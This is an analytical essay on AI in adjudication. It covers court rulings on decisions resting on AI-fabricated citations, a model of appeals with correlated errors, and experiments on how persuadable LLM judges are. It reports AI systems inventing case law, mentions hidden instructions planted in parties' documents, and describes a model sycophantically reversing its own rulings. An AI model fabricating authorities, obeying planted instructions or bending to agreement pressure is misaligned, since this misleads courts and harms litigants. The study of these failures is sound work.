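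The judge also had to decide whether the fault mattered, because a trivial irregularity does not justify annulment. He found that it had probably affected the result significantly, since proper checking might have made the arbitrator reconsider. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because the arbitrator could have reached the same result by citing a real case. The judge had relied on that case when he rejected the public policy argument. It was a 2012 decision in which the Court of Appeal upheld a 120-day notice rule in a construction contract. But according to the judgment, another arbitrator had apparently decided the same issue differently, so a new hearing could still change the result.

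The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Justice Sheehan added that courts should not set aside every award that contains a false reference. The result might be different if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor point, or if the case was an appeal or judicial review, where the court applies other standards.

Courts in other countries may follow the same reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec ground closely mirrors one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. In England, the losing party would have to show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, and might fail if the outcome would have been the same without it.

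English law also bars a party from raising an objection later if it could have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence during the arbitration. If one side's advocate model generates a fake case, the other side doesn't look it up, and the arbitrator relies on it, the loser may have no remedy, because checking a citation takes only minutes. The bar would not apply if the arbitrator introduced the fake case in the award.

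### FJL v TGO

A divorced father in Johannesburg wanted to move his two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (a practising lawyer sitting temporarily) ruled that the children should stay. In March 2026 he refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the ruling take effect while the father pursued the matter in a higher court. The father had an automatic right to appeal against that last order. *FJL v TGO* (2026) is the Gauteng High Court's judgment on that appeal.

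Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's March judgment (the table in the High Court's judgment has 12 rows). The March judgment gave the wrong reference for some real cases, and some of its quotations contained sentences from other cases. It cited one authority, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs, but that case did not exist. The senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates and a court researcher both confirmed the list. The acting judge had written that the mother's junior counsel supplied some of the references, but both sides agreed that she had supplied none of the incorrect ones.

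The court made no finding that AI was used. Two of the three judges, Wright and Mahosi, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She said AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe reference, but expressly made no finding. The acting judge had not yet been heard, and she thought it would be improper to question him in private.

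Section 34 of the South African Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. She would have held that the father's section 34 right was infringed if she had been able to conclude that AI generated the reasoning and that a machine was the true decision-maker. These remarks don't bind other courts, because the decision did not depend on them. She also regarded an invented authority as more serious when it comes from a judge than from a lawyer, because opposing lawyers normally check each other's citations but can't check a judge's before the ruling is delivered.

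The father's counsel accepted that the errors did not make the order void, but argued that the father was entitled to have the real law applied. Justice Opperman therefore considered the question afresh, using real authorities, and reached the same result as the acting judge. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered the father to pay costs, even though his lawyers had found the errors. Justice Opperman sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation.

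She also cited *Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality*, in which a court paused a disciplinary case pending a challenge to the chairperson's rulings. The chairperson had cited cases that did not exist.

### India's stricter rule

The Supreme Court of India was much stricter in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), decided on 2 July. A bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024. A suspended director of the company appealed. The appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal in September 2025, listing six authorities that the first tribunal had relied on.

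In the Supreme Court, the director's counsel said that these authorities were fake and probably AI-generated. The judges checked all six and found that three of the citations did not exist. The other three led to real judgments, but the paragraphs attributed to them did not appear there, and one also had the wrong case name. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal had repeated the list without noticing anything wrong.

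The Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated and cancelled both rulings. It held that a decision based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that a court must set it aside if even "an iota" of the material enters the process, whether or not it influenced the result. The judges expressed no view on the merits. They sent the case back to the first tribunal, asked it to decide, preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to maintain the status quo until then.

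Under the Indian rule, nobody has to guess how the case would have gone without the fake authorities, which was the difficult part of ARIHQ. The rule also gives judges a strong reason to check authorities. But it can harm a party who did nothing wrong. The bank hadn't cited the fake cases, yet it lost a ruling it had held for almost two years. Where a higher court can decide the question itself, the South African approach seems better, because the loser gets a decision on real law without starting again. In arbitration, the court usually has to choose between annulling the award and leaving it in place.

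### Two American cases that did not reach the AI question

*LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.* began before ARIHQ but ended without an answer to whether an arbitrator's alleged reliance on AI justified cancelling an award. Mr LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam games store. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefing, over the Christmas holidays. He had allegedly mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past and that he wanted to finish before a trip. In April 2025, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by outsourcing his role to AI.

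His evidence was weaker than the evidence in Quebec. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a legal blog, quotes the petition. The award contained uncited statements that nobody had argued or proved, such as one about horror elements on the children's platform Roblox. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote that paragraph, and the answer suggested that it did. But a human arbitrator can also bring in facts from outside the record, and a chatbot's answer about who wrote a paragraph is poor evidence.

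Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration counsel for submitting citations that AI had fabricated. It added that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it. On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for this kind of federal case. She did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether he was allowed to.

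In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada family court judge Mari Parlade personally, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to rule on his motions. According to FindLaw, he argued that this violated his Fourteenth Amendment right to a fair tribunal. American judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits unless they act without any jurisdiction or the act is not judicial. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought could not be a judicial act.

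The federal court in Nevada disagreed and dismissed the case for good on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*, sets out the test the court used. Courts ask whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets this test even if Phillips was right that the judge used AI. Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports that allegation.

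The result does not conflict with ARIHQ. Judicial immunity protects judges from being sued over their work, but it doesn't prevent appeals of their rulings. A litigant with evidence of delegation should therefore challenge the ruling rather than sue the judge.

### The comparison with clerks

Justice Sheehan and Justice Opperman both cared about whether the person appointed to decide had exercised their own judgment. The Indian judges also insisted on human control over every stage of adjudication, although their rule for cancelling a ruling does not depend on who did the thinking. One objection is that law clerks have for generations written first drafts that judges edit and sign, and losing parties seldom find out.

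In 1999, Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitration award while he was a trainee lawyer assisting the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds (*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo, 2026). The losing company learned of this from the detailed fee note and asked the courts to cancel the award. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

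In Canada, too, copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held this in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, where the trial judge had copied much of the plaintiffs' written argument almost word for word (discussed in Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). The loser has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. The same principle could protect a ruling that repeats whole pages an AI model wrote for the winner.

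The comparison with clerks is right up to a point. Justice Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks and research assistants as long as they remain responsible for the reasons, and he found nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. But Reynolds's award survived because of facts that would be absent if an arbitrator just gave an LLM the file and asked for an award. The parties had agreed that Reynolds would have an assistant who did substantive work. Reynolds told Milo his views before the drafting began, and afterwards he restructured the draft and made substantive edits.

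Clerks and AI also make different errors. A clerk may misread a case but will very rarely invent one, so a judge who knows the field can usually review a clerk's draft by reading it attentively. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis of FJL v TGO by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that AI fabrications look like law, so the judge's ordinary method of review no longer works. The judge has to open every source, which takes up some of the time AI saved.

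### Proving who did the thinking

In Quebec, India and South Africa, fake or garbled citations exposed the problem. Lee calls a citation that does not check out "the only reliable tell", but it misses people who check their citations. An arbitrator who thinks about a case for a week and then lets AI add the footnotes may have the award set aside. If an arbitrator delegates the entire decision to AI but looks up every citation, the award will probably stand.

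Better tools will make fake citations rarer. Software can check each citation in a draft against a legal database and remove the fake ones without anyone giving the decision more thought. Many decisions never contained fake citations. The reply to Ms Pritchard cited no cases, so an LLM could have written all of it and she would have had no citations to check.

The other evidence is mostly unavailable. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law keeps judicial deliberations confidential and presumes that judges honour their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be the drafts and the judge's instructions to the AI, but both are part of the confidential deliberations. The secrecy of deliberations was one of the reasons against delegating in ARIHQ, and in a future case it could prevent anyone from proving that delegation took place.

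If the dispute is about a deadline or a sum, the loser can often show that the ruling is wrong without knowing who wrote it, provided there is an appeal. Showing an error is much harder when the ruling depends on whether a witness was believable or what is best for a child. An appeal court usually defers to the first judge on such questions because that judge heard the evidence. It would give the same deference to a fluent ruling by a machine if nobody knew a machine had made it.

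It would help if judges disclosed their use of AI, but few have to. Under New Zealand's guidance, judges do not need to disclose that they used a chatbot, and the English guidance imposes no general duty to do so either. Guidelines from a Council of Europe body in December 2025 state that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling were produced with the help of generative AI, but Webber Wentzel found no binding instrument anywhere that requires judges to disclose this.

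Quebec's courts issued joint guidelines on 31 August 2026. According to Lee, the newspaper *La Presse* had reported a few months earlier that a Quebec judge's decision contained fake case law. The *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* cover the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts. The guidelines are recommendations, and they advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting any part of the analysis.

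Judges may consider using AI for lesser tasks, such as building a chronology from facts they have already identified, finding information in a specified document, or summarising testimony without interpreting it. The guidelines allow a tool to report what a witness said and in what order, but leave the judge to decide which parts are relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because any summary leaves something out. If a summary of Ms Pritchard's file omitted the dates of the payroll entries, the judge would have no reason to suspect duplicates.

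The guidelines also warn judges against giving an AI the parties' documents unchecked, because these can contain hidden instructions. The guidelines are stricter than the pilot project described in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025), which let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments.

The guidelines end with a checklist that covers whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would be much better evidence of independent judgment than the accuracy of the footnotes. But the checklist is optional, and the guidelines don't require judges to tell the parties that they used AI.

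According to media reports that Webber Wentzel cites, a draft policy in South Africa would require judicial officers to disclose any material contribution of generative AI to a court document, including which tool they used and what it did. An appeal court could then examine the judge's own account of how they used AI. But the court would have to rely on judges to report their own use, and omissions would be hard to detect unless the ruling contained a fake citation.

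## What an appeal can correct when both tiers make the same mistakes

Even if Ms Pritchard could prove that an LLM wrote the agency's reply, she would still need a reviewer to reach a different decision about the debt. Her chances depend on how often the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first decision-maker. For the system as a whole, the results also depend on who asks for a review. A small model with two tiers, a first decision-maker and a reviewer, puts rough numbers on both effects. The numbers are illustrative, except for a correlation of 0.39, which comes from an experiment.

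### Appeals as a way of finding errors

Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) gives the best-known economic explanation of appeals. It argues that losing parties have information about whether a decision was wrong, and that a right of appeal lets society use it. If people with good grounds are the most likely to appeal, the higher tribunal can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases. That can be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully. The argument also explains why the loser, not the higher tribunal, decides whether an appeal takes place.

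Ms Pritchard had information of this kind. She knew that she had reported her wages honestly, and the agency did not.

### Two tiers that err together

Suppose an arbiter model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10 per cent. A second model with the same error rate then reviews those 100 cases. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will repeat 10 of the mistakes and correct the other 90.

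Two similar models are likely to have correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The correlation φ (phi) is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both tiers err on exactly the same cases. By the definition of a correlation, both tiers get a case wrong with probability p² + φp(1−p). Dividing this by p gives the chance that the reviewer repeats an error the first tier has already made:

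p + φ(1−p)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average φ of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLMs judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The figure may well be different for legal disputes. With φ at 0.39, the chance that the reviewer repeats an error rises from 10 to 45 per cent, so it corrects 55 of the 100 mistakes instead of 90.

If both models erred only 1 per cent of the time and φ stayed the same, far fewer people would receive a wrong decision, but the reviewer would still repeat about 40 per cent of the first model's errors. As the error rate p approaches zero, the chance that the reviewer repeats an error approaches φ.

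One advantage of correlated errors is that the reviewer is less likely to overturn a correct decision. The chance of that is p(1−φ), or about 6 per cent here, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent.

### Who appeals

Most people who lose do not appeal. Let a be the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b the share of right ones. The final error rate is then:

p(1−a) + pa[p + φ(1−p)] + (1−p)bp(1−φ)

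The formula adds the errors nobody appeals, the appealed errors the reviewer repeats, and the right decisions the reviewer overturns. If people appeal half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones, an independent reviewer cuts the error rate from 10 to 6.4 per cent. A reviewer whose errors correlate with the first tier's at φ = 0.39 cuts it only to 7.8 per cent. Correlations between individual pairs of models in Kohli's experiment ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which would give final error rates between 7.0 and 8.6 per cent.

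The formula simplifies to p − p(1−p)(1−φ)(a−b), so appeals reduce total error in proportion to a − b. If people appeal right and wrong decisions at the same rate, total error stays at 10 per cent whatever φ is, because the reviewer replaces a random sample of decisions with new ones that are wrong just as often.

Assuming that people appeal half of wrong decisions (a = 0.5) is generous. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 188 Los Angeles debt cases that the creditor won because the debtor never responded. The court should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent of them. Only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond. Responding to a lawsuit isn't the same as appealing, but if people appealed 6 per cent of wrong decisions and no right ones, even an independent reviewer would cut error only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. The choice of reviewer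 would then hardly matter.

Benefit cases have a further limit because usually only the claimant appeals. Shavell (2006) points out in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that appeals then do not correct decisions that wrongly favour the claimant. If half of an agency's errors favour the claimant, *a* cannot exceed 0.5 even if everyone the agency has wronged appeals.

### When an appeal costs almost nothing

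The gap between a and b exists partly because appealing takes effort. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) includes a simple model in which people represent themselves only if the chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth, exceeds the cost of drafting. Suppose Ms Pritchard counts the effort of writing an appeal against her £3,200 debt as a £320 cost. She will appeal only if she thinks her chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a chatbot reduces that cost to £16, any chance above half a per cent is enough, so appealing can be worthwhile even for people who are fairly sure the agency is right.

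Suppose a rises to 0.8 as a result, and b to 0.6. Out of 1,000 decisions, appeals more than quadruple, from 140 to 620. But the gap between a and b halves, so the similar machine now leaves the error rate at 8.9 per cent, up from 7.8.

Easier drafting could also widen the gap, since many people with good cases never appeal. If a rose to 0.9 and b only to 0.3, the final error rate would fall to 6.7 per cent. That might happen if chatbots told people when they had no case. They could also help people find evidence. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), which predicts that requests to governments will rise as AI agents make them easier to submit, notes that agents could help applicants gather all the relevant information.

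A little evidence supports the pessimistic version. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared US federal complaints filed by people without lawyers. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of those whose style suggested AI drafting and 53.6 per cent of the others. The difference could arise because the cases were weaker or because a chatbot presented good cases badly. The study also covered new lawsuits, not appeals.

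A flood of appeals also makes the fact that someone appealed less informative to a reviewer. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's 1995 theory for assuming that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial, but Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not find the criticism troubling. In the two-tier model, 36 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong before the flood, compared with 10 per cent of all decisions. After the flood, only 13 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong, so a reviewer has little reason to be more suspicious of an appealed decision than of any other.

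The letter may become less informative too. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where workers send written proposals to employers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a well-tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent after the site introduced an AI writing tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' past records. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated the same market with written applications that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed. Benefits officials who took a careful letter as a sign of a careful claimant will probably also have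 to rely more on documents.

Weak appeals were common before chatbots. About three-quarters of American appeals failed, according to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). In his worked example, an appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so an appeal with a 15 per cent chance of success has an expected benefit of $37,500. Appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal too often. Shavell considers fees and a cheap, optional preliminary review before a full appeal.

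A fee would deter people with weak cases, but also people who can't afford it, such as Ms Pritchard, who is in dispute with the agency over money she doesn't have. An LLM could easily do the preliminary review, but if it resembles the arbiter model, it will tend to reject the appeals in which it makes the same mistake as the arbiter.

### A less accurate reviewer with different mistakes

Suppose a person reviews the appeals and gets 15 per cent of cases wrong, but the person's errors correlate only weakly with the machine's (φ = 0.1). When the two error rates differ, the chance that both tiers are wrong is pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), where q is the reviewer's error rate. The final error rate is about 7.5 per cent, slightly better than the 7.8 per cent with the similar machine, even though the person makes 50 per cent more errors than that machine.

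The table gives rounded results per 1,000 first decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| Share appealed | Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of wrong, 10% of right | Independent machine | 45 | 9 | 64 |
| 50% of wrong, 10% of right | Similar machine | 27 | 5 | 78 |
| 50% of wrong, 10% of right | Human | 37 | 12 | 75 |
| 80% of wrong, 60% of right | Independent machine | 72 | 54 | 82 |
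| 80% of wrong, 60% of right | Similar machine | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| 80% of wrong, 60% of right | Human | 59 | 75 | 115 |

The human corrects more errors than the similar machine in both situations. But when most people appeal, the human also overturns so many right decisions that there would be fewer errors with no appeals at all. This reviewer reduces error only if people appeal wrong decisions at least 1.7 times as often as right ones. So the case for a human reviewer who is less accurate than the machine depends on people appealing selectively, which they may stop doing once appeals are easy to draft. A person with 620 files to read instead of 140 would probably also make more mistakes.

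The human's advantage also depends on actually reviewing the cases. If the reviewer upholds the first ruling in some share of appeals without looking at them, the benefit of the appeals falls by the same share. If that share is more than about one in nine, the human does worse than the similar machine in the first situation. Automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could easily push the share above that level. An LLM can also defer to the first ruling if its instructions are written as if that ruling was right.

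### New evidence

In the model so far, φ depends only on the two decision-makers, but errors also correlate when both tiers use the same records. Anyone who recalculates Ms Pritchard's debt from the agency's payroll total will get £3,200, whether they are a judge, an official or an LLM from a different company. In her case the chance of a repeated error is close to 100 per cent until someone checks whether the total is right. An average φ hides such differences between cases. A repeat rate of 45 per cent might mean that every appellant faces similar odds, or that some have almost no chance and the rest are nearly sure to win.

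New evidence can help more than a new reviewer. The LLM that rejected Ms Pritchard's first letter might find the duplicates if it had her payslips, while a careful human without the payslips would probably uphold the debt. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the related argument that some errors originate outside a machine-learning model's internal logic. An explanation of how the model reached its result may not expose these errors. Under the paper's standard, challengers need only show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. Ms Pritchard could meet that standard with one payslip that did not match the agency's figure for the month.

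When both tiers make the same mistakes, a fresh review that accepts new documents is better than a judicial review or an application for annulment. A court hearing either of those seldom considers new evidence about the merits, so it can leave an error in the records uncorrected even if its judges are very different from the first decision-maker.

### Many institutions relying on one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, it can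 be rational for both firms to choose the algorithm even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used human rankings.

They illustrate the intuition with a committee that has to hire two people. It can take the top two names on its list, or it can hire the first, meet again the next day and make a new list for the second. Under the same conditions, the new list is better because the committee may notice someone it underrated the first time. A fresh appeal offers a similar second chance, although the reviewer decides the same case again instead of choosing from the remaining candidates. In both models, a less accurate human can be worth having because of what the human does differently.

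The worry that one algorithm could shut the same people out everywhere applies better to appeals than to the job market, where critics usually raise it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people miss out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose, also finds no grave risk in the setting it studies. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument fails if everyone above a fixed threshold gets a place, because then a second, different algorithm gives people another chance to pass. Benefits work this way, since the agency has no fixed number of awards and correcting Ms Pritchard's debt takes nothing from another claimant.

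Hedden and Raghavan also find it somewhat persuasive that several different algorithms bring more information than one. They suggest that an institution could combine them into one system, though they doubt whether this is practical. They see an advantage in monoculture, since bias is easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the two-tier model with φ at 0.39, if both tiers reviewed all 1,000 cases, both would get 45 of the same cases wrong, against an expected 10, so the ratio is 4.5.

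They also trained sets of models on credit and census data. Models that learned from the same records generally failed the same people more often than models that learned from separate samples. Their error rates were almost identical, so an agency that compared only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group could miss it too. Results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). In the tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people most. A shared foundation model is therefore a reason to measure φ, but it doesn't prove that φ is high.

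### The threat of appeal and the making of precedent

Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody challenges. In Shavell's 2006 model, adjudicators dislike being overruled and can predict which decisions people will appeal. They therefore stay close to what the higher court would decide, and in the simplest version nobody appeals. An LLM has no career incentive to avoid reversals, but the agency that runs it may want to avoid them and can change the LLM's instructions or replace it. This pressure reduces only the errors that the reviewer would catch. If both tiers make the same mistake, the reviewer upholds the decision and the agency has no reason to look for the fault.

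A reviewer whose rulings set precedent also affects later cases. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model a lower court that learns its rule from a higher court's past rulings. In one version, cases are points on a line and the lower court copies the ruling in the nearest past case. A litigant who cares more about the rule than any single case can gain by bringing a case that is certain to lose, because the loss changes how the lower court decides nearby cases. A badly chosen case can do damage that no later case can fully undo. The model is deliberately unrealistic, but cheap drafting would make it easier for an organisation to prepare many possible test cases and take only the most useful to court.

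Precedent makes a shared error more harmful. Suppose 400 people have debts based on the same employer's duplicate records, and the first of them to appeal argues that an agency may not rely on payroll totals it hasn't checked. The other 399 can rely on the ruling if the reviewer gets this right, but if the reviewer repeats the arbiter model's mistake, the agency can cite the ruling against them. In the UK this could happen only above the First-tier Tribunal, whose decisions do not bind later cases.

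## Experiments on AI judges that hear AI-written arguments

The two-tier model of appeals gave each decision-maker a fixed error rate, whatever the parties wrote. But an AI arbiter reads the parties' arguments before it rules, so its decisions may depend on who wrote them. Researchers have tested this by giving judge models the same case repeatedly, either unchanged, with different arguments, or with the arguments in a different order.

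### How much the advocate matters

Persuadability is how much a judge's decision depends on who wrote the arguments, with the merits held fixed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, measured it in the closest test so far of AI judges hearing AI advocates. They wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, with five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. An LLM condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

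The advocates were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts and the legal question alone, and five more after also seeing a summary of the real parties' arguments, for a total of 1,200. The advocates were instructed to be honest and faithful to the facts, so the results don't cover litigants who lie or who hide instructions to the judge in a submission.

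In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. It had to decide as a court in the relevant country would. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model but gave it different amounts of room to reason before answering. Each set-up decided 1,200 trials, for a total of 24,000.

The advocates appeared at random on either side, so none of them had the better cases overall. A judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, the measure of persuadability is:

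|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 70 of 100 trials and the other wins 30, persuadability is 40/200, or 0.2. The stronger advocate's win rate is 20 percentage points above an even split. The measure runs from 0, when the two advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one always wins.

Every judge set-up was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 per cent to over 90 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

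Suppose an insurer uses a model like GPT-5.1 to argue its case and a policyholder uses a free chatbot about as good as GPT-4o. In a case that could go either way, the policyholder's chance of winning would fall from 50 per cent to between 10 and 37 per cent. But Suttle and Lillis chose their advocates because early tests had shown large differences in persuasiveness, and two current chatbots might be much closer. Most judges found Claude and Gemini about equally persuasive.

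### Changing the order of the arguments

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an argument because of the order in which it appears. Suttle and Lillis tested for it by repeating the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments swapped. The swap changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. A judge that tossed a coin would change the winner in about 50 per cent.

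A judge can be very sensitive to the order of the parties without favouring the first or the second overall. The small model GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, changed the most rulings when the order changed, but chose the first party about half the time. An agency that checked only for an overall preference would have missed this sensitivity. Seven of the 20 set-ups in the published table did have a significant preference. Mistral Small had the strongest, choosing the first party only 35 per cent of the time.

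Some of the changes are probably random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest figure, gave its less common answer in 8 to 11 per cent of runs when given no arguments, so the order may have had little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its less common answer in only 3 to 5 per cent of such runs, yet the swap changed 16 to 18 per cent of its rulings.

An agency could run each dispute twice, switching the order of the two sides' arguments, and send it to a person if the results differ. That would roughly double the computing cost, which is small compared with the cost of an official's time.

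### Firm judgment or inability to judge

Whether low persuadability is a good quality in a judge depends on its cause. The judge may have formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so each advocate wins about half the time by luck. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability of any set-up, and its reaction to a change of order suggests the second cause.

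Suttle and Lillis separated the two explanations with one-sided trials. Each judge model first decided a case from only the facts and the legal question. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, and no argument from the other side. A model with a view of its own should usually keep to it, but a model that can't evaluate arguments will tend to accept whatever it reads. In a second version, the judge also saw its earlier ruling before the argument.

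The table compares five judges that were almost equally persuadable when both sides argued. The other columns give the share of rulings that changed.

| Judge model | Persuadability, both sides arguing | Order swapped | One opposing argument | One opposing argument, own ruling shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
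| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Mistral Small | 0.12 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The large models mostly kept to their rulings, so their low persuadability probably reflects an assessment of the case. The two small models changed theirs in response to almost any argument. When both sides argued, the opposing arguments presumably cancelled out, which made these models seem hard to persuade. An agency that chose its arbiter model by the first column alone could easily pick the worst judge in the table.

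The last column matters for internal reconsideration, in which an arbiter model may see its first ruling along with the complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its ruling when it saw that ruling as when it didn't. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 became somewhat less likely to change its ruling. So if an agency answers complaints in the same conversation as the original decision, one model might change its ruling for many people who object and another might keep its ruling, whether or not the objections are good. Giving the reviewing model the file and the complaint without the first ruling would avoid both problems.

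### What wins the argument

Persuadable judges would be less of a concern if the better advocates won by making better legal points. Suttle and Lillis tested whether they do by having GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges. Only one copy had the summary of the real parties' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. This is unlikely to be luck, so legal content has some effect on who wins.

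However, the ability to find good points doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between advocates. When all the advocates had the summary, weak ones no longer had to find the good points themselves, so the gap should have narrowed. It did narrow in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Judges also tended to be most persuadable on American cases, less on English ones, and least on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as further evidence that content matters, because LLMs probably know American law best and so have more legal material to argue with. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could come from the particular cases chosen.

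The effect of making more points also varied between judge models. In the four set-ups using Qwen models, the advocate that made more separate points won 55 to 59 per cent of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, that advocate won only 43 to 45 per cent of the time. A litigant who knew which model would decide could add or cut points accordingly, and a company with thousands of disputes before the same arbiter model could learn from its own results whether making more points helped.

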